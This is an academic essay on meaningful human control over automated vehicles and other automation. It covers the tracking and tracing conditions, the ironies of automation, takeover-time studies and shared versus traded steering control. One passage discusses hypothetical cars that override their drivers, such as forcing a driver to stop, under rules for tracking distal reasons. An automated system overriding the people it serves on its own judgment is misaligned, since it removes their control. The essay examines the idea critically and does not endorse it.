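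The mechanism must also be the person's own. People make it their own by taking responsibility for it, which means believing, on appropriate evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons quite reliably but does not meet this condition, because the reasons are somebody else's.

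Fischer and Ravizza mainly described what happens inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to artefacts, citing philosophers who think the mind extends into tools. The extension hardly needs such a bold premise, because people act through cars and weapons, and how well those actions respond to reasons depends partly on the equipment.

### Tracking

To define responsiveness for a mechanism that includes machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer is watching Federer beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final and goes to the kitchen for coffee. It starts to rain, and the broadcaster switches to last year's final between the same players. The viewer returns, sees Federer serving at match point, turns off the television and concludes that Federer is this year's champion. Play later resumes and Federer does win.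 The viewer's belief is true and justified, but it does not seem to be knowledge. According to Nozick, a person S knows a proposition P only if:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe P.
4. If P were true, S would believe P.

The viewer fails the third condition, because they would have believed in Federer's victory even if he had lost.

The same kind of test applies to machines. A weapon's sensors track the presence of children if they would register children when any were present and not otherwise. The weapon's behaviour must also track people's moral reasons, so that it would change if those reasons changed. The tracking condition therefore requires a system under meaningful human control to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices or layers of software lie between a person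 and the effects.

Good results alone do not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs contained snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The lane-centring software on the worn bend has a similar flaw, because it tracks the paint, which usually follows the road, instead of the road itself.

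But the system also includes the driver. If the driver sees early enough that the markings end, and would steer if the car did not, the car and driver together track the reason to stay in the lane. If the driver notices only once the car drifts, the two together probably do not track it. So whether the system satisfies tracking can depend on the driver as well as the road. No real system responds correctly every time, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone must set a reasonable reliability threshold for each purpose. They do not propose one, so their account needs an outside standard, as the account of control gaps does.

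How well operators can use an indicator also depends on what they know about it. A crew who know that a fuel gauge always reads 10% too high can still work out how much fuel they have, but a new crew who haven't been told will overestimate it. Similarly, a green dashboard symbol need not mislead a driver who knows it only means that lane centring is on, but someone in a hire car may think it means the camera can see the lane.

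### Tracing

The second condition develops Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the person's own. It also draws on the idea, familiar from the case of the drunk driver, that responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice, sometimes somebody else's. With complex machines, there may be many people to consider. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system:

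- (a) understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and how its use may affect the world; and
- (b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately praise or blame them for those effects, given their role.

The same person must meet both of tracing's requirements. Suppose the engineers know that lane centring can lose the line without an alarm, but assume that the driver answers for the consequences. The driver accepts that responsibility but thinks the green symbol shows that the car can detect the lane. Each meets only one requirement, so nobody satisfies tracing. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe carmakers who create this situation by shifting responsibility to drivers through terms and conditions.

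An attempt to score tracing shows how easily the same-person requirement can get lost. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, present a procedure that rates everyone involved on a six-point scale. It covers operational control, human involvement, understanding of the system and understanding of one's own moral responsibility. The procedure takes the highest score anyone achieves on each aspect, and the lowest of these four becomes the result. Suppose the first two aspects both score 6 and the others are as follows (the numbers are invented):

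| Person | Understands the system | Understands own responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 6 | 1 |
| Driver | 1 | 6 |

The result is 6, a perfect score, although neither person satisfies the tracing condition. The procedure takes the highest score anyone has on each aspect, then the lowest of those. At least for the two kinds of understanding, the condition instead requires taking each person's lowest score first, then the highest of those, which gives 1.

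The phrase "in a position to understand" is another weak point. A driver who has a manual in the glove compartment but hasn't read it is in a position to understand the car, though only in a minimal sense. If that were enough, almost any manufacturer could satisfy the tracing condition by printing a warning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven evidently want more, because they ask designers to investigate whether drivers are able and motivated in practice to do their part, and to fill gaps with training and licensing.

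### The duty to check in advance

An operator who is unable to do the right thing in an emergency may still be responsible, because they should have found this out earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system that can make it swerve to safety and coordinates the manoeuvre with other aircraft nearby. (On most airliners, the real system gives an instruction to climb or descend, and the crew fly the manoeuvre.) The default policy is to defer to the system in a split-second emergency, but the pilot may override it in some cases, such as when the pilot of the other aircraft is obviously overriding theirs.

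The pilot has an obligation to avoid a collision. Before relying on the cockpit, the pilot must therefore check whether it will let them meet that obligation, or have someone else inspect it. If the pilot could have checked but did not, and later finds that the system leaves no way to avoid a collision, the pilot can be responsible for the accident because of the missed check.

No pilot can inspect everything, however, so pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. These people have what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call a second-order responsibility for the operator's first-order responsibility. If the pilot checked properly and someone upstream did not do their job, responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers and producers have a matching duty not to make the operator's check impossible or unduly difficult, and arguably to make it easier.

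Before using lane centring on a country road, a driver should find out whether it needs lane markings and whether it sounds an alarm when it loses them. Learning this by trial on a bend with worn markings would be dangerous. The manufacturer could provide a display of the lines the camera currently detects, a short demonstration on first use and a plain list of unsuitable roads. It should also announce any software update that changes the feature, since what the driver learned earlier may no longer be true.

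In practice, several people can share the duty without any of them taking it on. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report on a focus group, published in 2020, in which Dutch driving examiners said that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure that drivers understand the assistance systems in their cars. Only 11 examiners gave this view, but they are well placed to see what drivers learn. They also doubted that training could prepare every driver to monitor automation. If they are right, a driver might check the car conscientiously and still be unable to monitor it properly.

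### Proximal and distal reasons

To turn tracking into a design requirement, engineers need to know which reasons a car should respond to. Traffic psychologists often follow John Michon in dividing driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvres and operational control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio combine this division with the philosophy of action to arrange reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. Proximal reasons, such as an intention to steer right, are simple and usually close in time to the behaviour. Distal reasons are more complex and usually further from it. The driver may be steering right to leave the motorway and get home, so that they can go to bed early and do well at work the next day. Traffic law and social norms are even more distal, and they involve other people, such as regulators, whose reasons the car should track.

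Current cars usually respond well to a driver's proximal reasons. If the driver turns the wheel, the car turns. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that this was not enough in 2016, when a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing its path and killed its driver. The car would have braked if he had braked, but he also had a distal reason, to arrive safely. The car could not detect the lorry, nor could it stop itself on detecting that he was not going to intervene. The driver monitoring that R171 now requires addresses part of this problem.

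For a lane-assist car, serving the distal reason could mean slowing down when the markings fade and the driver is looking away. This requires more automation, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can bring more meaningful human control. They also sketch two rules for a highly automated car:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
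2. Respond to the most proximal reason that the first rule allows.

In one story, Lucy insists on driving herself home in thick fog. Her car lets her, but swerves round a wreck she has not seen, because her intention to go straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John comes to the same spot and wants to drive past. His car overrides him, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, as the law requires.

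Lucy would presumably welcome what the car did, but John's case shows that tracking can mean controlling the driver on behalf of someone else. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not advocate such cars, and they say that different rules could give drivers more freedom. The first rule is also too crude as it stands. A driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a cyclist has a proximal intention that conflicts with a traffic law, so a car that followed the rule literally would prevent the manoeuvre.

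### Four properties of the system

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose four properties that engineers can work towards. Researchers have since tested these properties in a driving simulator.

The system should have an explicit *moral operational design domain* and stay within it. An ordinary operational design domain describes where a system can work, and the moral one adds where it ought to work. Lane centring might work well on a clearly marked street outside a school, but the manufacturer might still block it there when children are arriving. On the worn bend, the ordinary limits would be enough if the car enforced them, but Level 2 features are not required to do so.

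People and software should also have *compatible representations* of the situation, their roles and each other's limits. A mismatch is dangerous if the driver believes the car is in control while the software treats the driver as in control. A lane-assist car could display whether it detects the lane lines, and use a camera to estimate whether the driver is watching the road.

The third property concerns *ability and authority*. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt the principle that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability:

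responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The driver of a lane-assist car has the authority to override it at any time, but has little ability to do so usefully with only a second to react. Taking away the authority would make this worse, because nobody else could correct the steering. The sensible remedy is to increase the driver's ability, for instance with an earlier alarm. Another option is shared control, in which the driver and the software steer together throughout.

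Finally, *explicit links* should connect the machine's actions to human decisions. People who make morally significant decisions should know at the time that they are responsible for them, and investigators should be able to identify those decisions afterwards. The manufacturer of the lane-assist car would record who allowed the feature to keep running without an alarm after it lost the lane lines, and why. The car would store what its camera detected before a crash.

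Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a system entirely without one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that having all four does not guarantee such control. How much of each property is enough depends on the context, and they leave this to case-by-case analysis.

### Calvert's operational principles

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews work on weapons, cars and health care and derives nine principles for autonomous systems in general. Three of them are tracking, tracing and the distinction between distal and proximal influence. The table shows what the other six might change in a lane-assist car.

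| Principle | Possible change in a lane-assist car |
|---|---|
| Consider the whole system | Test the car together with ordinary drivers and worn markings |
| Use the conditions for both design and evaluation | Keep checking how drivers cope after the car goes on sale |
| Update the system at both distal and proximal levels | Add an alarm through a software update, and help drivers learn from experience |
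| Involve a broad range of stakeholders | Consult cyclists and road authorities about where the feature may run |
| Make joint human-machine control clear | Show who is steering and who must watch the road |
| Ensure redundancy | Use a stored map when the camera loses the lines |

Learning from experience is probably the least dependable of these. Calvert expects users to exert control better as they gain experience, but drivers can learn to correct an error only if they encounter it, and errors may be years apart. After thousands of uneventful kilometres, drivers could even come to believe that watching is unnecessary.

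Calvert notes that redundancy was not previously part of the theory of meaningful human control. A stored map makes the car safer but gives nobody more understanding or influence. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would class the map as safety engineering. It is worth having, but a manufacturer should not treat it as an improvement in the driver's control.

The principles list what enablers should consider but give no standard for when they have done enough. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, accepts this and treats meaningful human control as a guide to design rather than a state that a system fully reaches. From driver interviews and simulator experiments, Suryana also concludes that measurements of behaviour can capture aspects of tracking but are not enough to establish tracing. The definitions would suggest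 this too, since a driver who holds the wheel correctly may still not know what the software can do.

### Control without an operator who can intervene

Neither tracking nor tracing requires an operator who can intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers, programmers or lawmakers instead of the operator's. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say the theory covers cases in which no operator has operational control. They also leave open whether the people whose reasons the system tracks must be the ones who satisfy the tracing condition.

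Suppose a driverless shuttle has no steering wheel. Its designers know it cannot deal safely with cyclists, so the city gives it a lane that cyclists cannot enter. The shuttle's behaviour reflects the designers' and the city's concern for cyclists, and an engineer understands its limits and accepts responsibility for it. The shuttle could therefore be under meaningful human control even though its passengers cannot intervene. Conversely, a driver with a working steering wheel may lack meaningful control because they misunderstand the car.

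This makes the account rather permissive, but its defenders could state more clearly that a delay can make a response useless. Designers put their reasons into the machine when they build or update it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that delay does not affect their scale of reasons, and give the example of a vehicle on Mars that responds about 14 minutes after someone on Earth decides to steer. But if a cyclist falls in front of a car in a way that no designer anticipated, a software update next month will not help. Only the machine, or a person who can act in time, can respond to such a reason.

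Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's argument implies that meaningful human control and reliance on an operator need to be assessed separately. The shuttle's enablers closed its control gap mainly by changing the conditions in which it runs. A Level 2 car's enablers instead rely on the driver to respond to what the software misses. If ordinary drivers cannot do this, the car and driver do not track the relevant reasons, however good the designers' intentions were. Evidence of such failures would count against that design but would not refute the theory of meaningful human control.

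### Whose reasons the machine should track

Veluwenkamp (2022) pointed out that "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is a mental state that moves someone to act, usually a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason to take it but no corresponding normative one. On the worn bend, a driver who has not noticed a cyclist may intend to go straight. A car that tracked this intention would hit the cyclist, while one that tracked the normative reason to avoid a collision would steer away.

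Veluwenkamp objects that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe reasons as intentions and plans, which are at best close to motivating reasons. He argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. An addict with an irresistible craving acts on a motive but cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping.

This correction leads to a harder problem. Some reasons are agent-relative: a man may have a reason to visit his mother because she is *his* mother. Others are agent-neutral. If the only reason for the visit is that it would produce happiness, anyone in a position to produce as much has the same reason. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Veluwenkamp argues as follows:

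1. An account of meaningful human control should identify who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in attributing that responsibility.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that role.
4. The account is therefore incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

The third premise is crucial. For a utilitarian, the cyclist's safety is as much a reason for the engineer and the transport minister as for the driver, so the car's response to it does not show whose reasons the car is tracking. The driver can steer and the engineer can only change the software, but this does not give the car different reasons to track. Tracking concerns how the car should move, and the agent-neutral reasons that bear on this are the same for all of them.

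Veluwenkamp considers three solutions. Defenders could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject many versions of consequentialism. They could say that systems should track motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but the theories of responsibility that the account came from would no longer support it. Veluwenkamp prefers the third option, which is to drop the second premise. Tracking would then concern only whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible.

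His solution is plausible, and it fits the control-gap account, which already separates unacceptable risk from blame. But it removes one use of the scale of reasons, since Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wanted the scale to help determine who is in control. It also relies more on tracing, and therefore on the vague phrase "in a position to understand".

### Control for bad ends

Meaningful human control does not guarantee that people will use a machine well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. The weapon does what she wants, and she understands what it can do and that she is responsible. In their view, this case meets the tracking and tracing conditions, and the commander is culpable. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues likewise say that meaningful human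 control is necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI.

The example is hard to reconcile with Veluwenkamp's correction. If tracking concerns normative reasons, the weapon fails the tracking condition because it does not respond to the facts that count against the attack. The commander is still responsible through tracing, but the weapon is not under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can call it controlled only if they count the commander's aims as the relevant reasons, even though those aims are bad reasons.

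A system has to track normative reasons to close a control gap. A driver who deliberately runs down a cyclist in a car that obeys every command is clearly to blame, so there is no responsibility gap. But the car's obedience does not reduce the risk to the cyclist.

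## Experiments on taking back and sharing control

A driver can make up for what a car misses only by noticing the problem and acting in time. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, predicted that automation would make people worse at both. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Experimenters have since tested parts of her prediction on drivers and pilots, mostly in simulators.

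### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers often automate a task because they think people do it unreliably. They then leave the operator to do whatever they could not automate, watch the machine, and step in when it fails. Bainbridge found this ironic because the machine takes over the easy parts, so the operator loses the practice that made the hard parts manageable.

She argued that manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the process oscillates around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only watching the process may have become a novice again. Something is usually wrong when the operator has to take over, so the operator then needs more skill than usual.

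Knowledge also fades when it isn't used. The supervisors of the first automated plants had once run them by hand, but their successors would lack that experience. Even a knowledgeable operator needs time to understand the current state of the process. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who must act at once can't do this.

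Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge concluded that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens. Making them keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She proposed alarms to do the monitoring, automatic systems whose failures are obvious, and a short spell of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. The most successful systems might need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. She did not rely on the operator for failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning. The response to these must be automatic and reliable, and if such a response cannot be provided and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The duty of moral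 control that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe leads to the same conclusion when nothing can close a control gap.

### Takeovers on request

Many takeover experiments put drivers in an emergency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied unhurried takeovers, such as before a planned motorway exit. Twenty-six drivers read a newspaper or watched the system, and resumed control when the car prompted them. According to a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society press release, *Over to You, Automation* (2017), the drivers were 20 to 52 years old, drove a simulator at 70 mph, and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Drivers with a secondary task took longer, and their times varied more. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers advised considering the range of times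 as well as the average.

The share of drivers who take over too late depends on how much takeover times vary, as well as on the typical time. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all drivers take over within 4 seconds, that the car allows 10 seconds, and that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. The share of drivers who are too late is then 1 − Φ(ln(10/4)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures how much takeover times vary between drivers. If σ is 0.5, about 3% of drivers are too late. If σ is 0.8, about 13% are too late, even though the median is still 4 seconds.

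Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times from these experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The table shows average differences between conditions within the same experiment.

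| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer rather than shorter time available | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device, rather than no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request rather than none | −0.58 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, rather than alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
| Audible rather than purely visual request* | −1.41 s |

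*Five or fewer experiments.

Drivers thus take longer to resume control when they have more time to do so. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. When people have time, they check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over. The driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study who took 25.7 seconds might therefore have been faster in an emergency.

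Zhang and colleagues also estimated each factor's effect while holding the others constant. Without its error terms and its corrections for missing data, their model of the mean takeover time T in seconds is:

ln T = 1.062 + 0.285L − 0.213A − 0.180V + 0.098N + 0.231H − 0.466U − 0.219M + 0.182R

Each letter on the right is 1 if the condition applies and 0 if it does not: Level 3 or higher (L), an audible request (A), a vibrating request (V), a visual task (N), a handheld device (H), high urgency (U), medium urgency (M) and other road users to take into account (R). For an urgent, audible request to a Level 3 driver who is reading from a mounted screen, the model gives 2.15 seconds. The model predicts the logarithm of the time, so the effects multiply. Holding the device multiplies the time by e^0.231, or about 1.26, which gives 2.71 seconds.

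These averages are well within the 10 seconds that Mercedes's Drive Pilot allowed, but they do not show that 10 seconds is safe. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe limit, because crashes come from unusually slow responses. Response times varied more in conditions with a longer mean (the correlation was 0.82). The published means also exclude participants who never reacted, so they leave out some of the worst performances.

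A fast takeover can be a bad one, since some drivers brake or swerve violently under time pressure. Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis covered only takeover time, although Liang (2025), from Delft University of Technology, credits it with observing that longer time budgets both lengthen takeover time and improve takeover performance. The conclusion about performance appears in Zhang and colleagues' summary of an earlier review of eleven studies, which concluded that less than 7 seconds is not enough for a fully distracted driver.

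Chalmers University of Technology describes a study by Linda Pipkorn, with Volvo Cars, of drivers on the E6 motorway in Gothenburg. She found that a takeover request could also contribute to drivers looking away from the road just as they were about to drive again. A dashboard message may well have this effect, because the driver has to read it.

### Failures without a warning

The meta-analysis has little data on silent failures, since only 34 of its 520 mean take-over times come from conditions without a take-over request. Comparisons within the same experiment show that drivers respond faster with a request. Across all experiments, however, the average was 2.75 seconds with a request and 2.40 without, probably because experiments with requests more often involved Level 3 cars and gave drivers more time.

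For a rough estimate at the worn bend, assume a Level 2 driver in an urgent situation, with no request, no other task and no other road users to consider. The model predicts that such a driver takes about 1.8 seconds on average to begin intervening. By then the car in the earlier example is entirely in the oncoming lane, and it needs further time to respond. A driver who is already holding the wheel should be faster, since Zhang and colleagues included only experiments in which drivers had their hands off it.

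Drivers can respond late to a hazard even while watching the road. In the simulator experiment *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with Level 2 automation than when driving manually, and they also came closer to a collision. Most drivers responded proactively to hazards when driving manually.

More reliable automation may delay the response further. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, cite an experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues in which drivers braked later in a takeover scenario when the automation had been completely reliable than when it had been right half the time. The drivers may have assumed the car would handle the situation. Bainbridge predicted something similar, although her argument concerned monitoring over much longer periods.

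*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. They supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene. Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limitations and their own responsibilities. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

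Victor and colleagues, who all worked at Volvo Cars, call this an expectation mismatch. The drivers saw the object but did not understand in time that they had to act. Bainbridge describes a similar problem in operators who write down numbers without noticing them. The result also shows a limit of driver-monitoring cameras, since one that checked these drivers' eyes and hands would have detected nothing wrong.

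The exact percentage deserves less weight, because with 76 drivers, a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 39% would be compatible with the result. The figure also combines the two objects, and a driver might reasonably think a bag less dangerous than a car. Still, the finding is a problem for a manufacturer that relies on reminders and instructions to close a control gap. Victor and colleagues conclude that automation should either not depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the car needs an active driver. Pipkorn concludes that cars that drive themselves should issue a takeover request in every situation that requires the driver's input, and should remain responsible for safe driving at least until the automation switches off.

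### What pilots forget

Pilots provide a better test of fading skill because many have years of experience with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots used, graded their flying, and asked what they were thinking about.

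The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft handling were mostly intact, even where they reported little practice. They had more frequent and serious trouble with the reasoning that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step, and recognising a failed instrument. Air France 447 crashed in 2009 after its crew lost reliable airspeed readings. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the reasoning tasks.

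This supports only part of Bainbridge's prediction. She expected both manual and cognitive skills to fade, but manual skills seem to last better than she feared. According to de Winter and colleagues, older laboratory research also suggests that people retain tracking skills, such as holding a moving object on target, better than procedures. In one experiment by Ammons and colleagues, participants learned to keep a model aeroplane level and pointing straight ahead despite disturbances. After a break of one or two years they were worse at first, but recovered in about 15 minutes. That may be fast enough on a long flight, but it is too slow for a driver who has to take over at a bend.

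None of this proves that automation caused the pilots' difficulties. De Winter and colleagues describe the evidence from Casner and others as correlational. Another simulator study found that short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, but the two groups flew different types of aircraft. A proper test would have some pilots avoid automation for a long time while others kept using it, which is difficult to arrange. The United States Federal Aviation Administration still asked airlines in 2017 to permit and encourage manual flying when conditions allow, much as Bainbridge had suggested for plant operators.

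### How trading differs from sharing

In traded control, either the human or the machine is in control at any moment. With adaptive cruise control, for example, the driver hands over control of the speed and takes it back by braking. The machine can also initiate the exchange, as automatic emergency braking does. In shared control, both act on the same task at the same time. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew this distinction in 1978.

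The usual form in cars is haptic shared control, in which the driver feels the automation's intentions as forces on the steering wheel or accelerator. A warning chime does not count, because it leaves the whole action to the driver. In a simplified version, the steering motor behaves like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle the software wants:

motor torque = K × (software's angle − actual angle)

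Ignoring the forces from the tyres, the driver can hold the wheel at a different angle by applying a torque equal and opposite to the software's. If K is 0.2 newton metres per degree and the driver wants to turn the wheel 5 degrees further than the software would, the driver has to apply 1 newton metre. A larger K gives the driver more help but makes the software's mistakes harder to correct.

On the worn bend, a driver with shared control would already be holding the wheel. As the road began to curve, the motor would keep pulling the wheel straight, and the driver would feel it resist the turn. Under traded control, the driver's hands could be slack, and the driver would have to take over before steering. Shared control puts the driver in a better position to notice that the software has lost the lane line, although it gives no explicit warning.

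### The case for each

De Winter and colleagues present the arguments as a debate, which grew out of about ten years of joint lectures. David Abbink argues for haptic shared control, Joost de Winter for traded control, and Sebastiaan Petermeijer looks for common ground.

Abbink thinks the ironies of automation result largely from trading control. He argues that aviation can tolerate them because its crews have training and time that drivers lack. He expects drivers who keep steering together with the automation to stay aware of the road, retain their skill and learn the system's limits by feel. His main example is a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues (2008), in which a sensor failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers with shared control stayed in their lane, while all those with traded control left the road.

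De Winter replies that such a badly timed failure is rare and that the everyday benefits of shared control are small. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road were on average 8.7 centimetres from the lane centre when steering manually and 7.4 with shared control. Full automation can do better than either. Drivers also went faster with shared control, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7, which may offset some of the added safety. When the driver and the software steer differently, the wheel pushes back, and drivers who find this annoying may switch the system off. De Winter also doubts that shared control preserves skill, because research on motor learning suggests that physically guiding people's movements can hamper learning.

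His strongest evidence concerns emergencies. In a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the car had to steer round a pedestrian. Under traded control the software steered alone, with the steering wheel disconnected, while under shared control the driver still influenced the path. Suppose, de Winter says, that the software steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the remaining 1%. From the experiment he then expects this many collisions per 1,000 emergencies:

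| Arrangement | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Traded control, software steers alone | 10 |
| Shared control with strong guidance | 55 |
| Shared control with weak guidance | 228 |

He calculates that the software alone would cause fewer collisions even if it were right only 75% of the time. That is a good argument for automatic emergency steering, but it doesn't show who should steer the rest of the time. The calculation assumes that an emergency has already begun and that the software usually handles it correctly. On the worn bend, the software causes the emergency, and the car would be certain to leave its lane if the software had sole control.

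Abbink wants to exclude emergency systems from the comparison because they act only at the last moment and nobody relies on them to drive. De Winter accuses him of excluding a counterexample by definition. Abbink's distinction is useful on the control-gap account because emergency braking counts as a barrier, and a car can have it and still share the ordinary steering with the driver.

Petermeijer proposes that the choice between traded and shared control should depend on how complex the surroundings are and how early the car can issue a takeover request. Traded control suits simple, structured roads, provided the car can bring itself to safety if the driver does not respond. Shared control suits more complex and changeable surroundings, and in a busy city centre the driver may have to take over completely. He illustrates this with hypothetical performance curves. He also reports a test-track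 experiment in which both arrangements used the same software and steered the car close to a parked one. The drivers preferred shared control, though the wheel resisted their corrections.

Petermeijer points out a gap in Abbink's case too, because there is little evidence that a physically engaged driver is also mentally engaged. Someone could hold the wheel for hours while thinking about something else. The test-track crashes that Victor and colleagues observed add to this worry, although those drivers were supervising automation and not necessarily sharing control with it.

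The two main speakers disagree less than they seem to. Abbink accepts that traded control is best once the automation is reliable enough for the manufacturer to take responsibility while it drives. He objects to trading control while holding the driver responsible for every failure. In 2022, de Winter could cite Mercedes-Benz's new Level 3 system as a sign of progress, but by 2026 the private car market was moving back towards Level 2, including hands-free versions. Abbink warned against this kind of hands-free car, which steers itself while the driver remains responsible.

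### Silent failures towards a motorcycle

Experiments have rarely compared taking back control with sharing it directly. George, Suryana, Abbink and colleagues (2026) did so in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, and also asked whether drivers felt in control and responsible.

The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, they drove along a two-lane country road, where they had to overtake slower vehicles and avoid oncoming ones. The car kept to 50 km/h, so they controlled only the steering. After four practice runs, each participant drove once manually and eight times with automation, four times in each mode. Each drive lasted about 103 seconds.

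In shared mode, the driver and the motor could both turn the wheel at any time. In traded mode, the automation gave up control when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque. It gradually resumed control once the torque had stayed below that level for more than a second. The software followed a recorded path, and in every automated drive this path led into a motorcycle unless the driver intervened. No alarm sounded, but drivers were told in the instructions that the automation might detect objects wrongly and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

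George and colleagues predicted a difference in each of eight driving measures, and the results confirmed four of the predictions. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, and a positive number means a higher value under traded control.

| Measure | Traded compared with shared | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | +1.33 | < 0.001 |
| Greatest steering torque | +0.57 | < 0.001 |
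| Shortest time to collision | −0.35 | 0.03 |
| Number of takeovers | −1.37 | < 0.001 |
| Conflict between driver's and motor's torque | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| Rate of steering reversals | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Jerkiness of the car's path | −0.10 | 0.36 |
| Deviation from the software's path | −0.10 | 0.48 |

Drivers reacted faster with shared control than with traded control, used less force and kept a larger safety margin from the motorcycle, measured as time to collision (the time left before impact if nobody changes course). But the two largest differences may partly reflect how the researchers measured them. They counted a takeover in shared mode whenever the driver began to push against the motor, but in traded mode only when the driver pushed hard enough to disengage the automation. They timed reactions in a similar way, so a driver who was already resting some weight on the wheel could register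 sooner in shared mode.

The safety margin does not have this weakness, and it matters more to the motorcyclist. But the evidence for it is weaker, because a p-value of 0.03 is not very strong on its own when researchers test eight predictions. The experiment also compared shared control with a rather basic form of traded control, without the alarms or takeover requests that a real car might have. George and colleagues acknowledge that neither version represented the state of the art and treat their results as preliminary evidence for the method.

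After each drive, the participants rated statements on a scale from 1 to 10. The statements were based on three of the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed for systems under meaningful human control, and two more covered safety and trust. The researchers confirmed only one of the 15 links they had predicted between these ratings and the driving measures: the more the driver and the motor pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them.

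The car followed the same kind of recorded path whatever the driver wanted, so it did not understand the driver's intentions. A manufacturer could therefore make drivers feel understood by adjusting the steering forces, without making the car any more responsive to their reasons.

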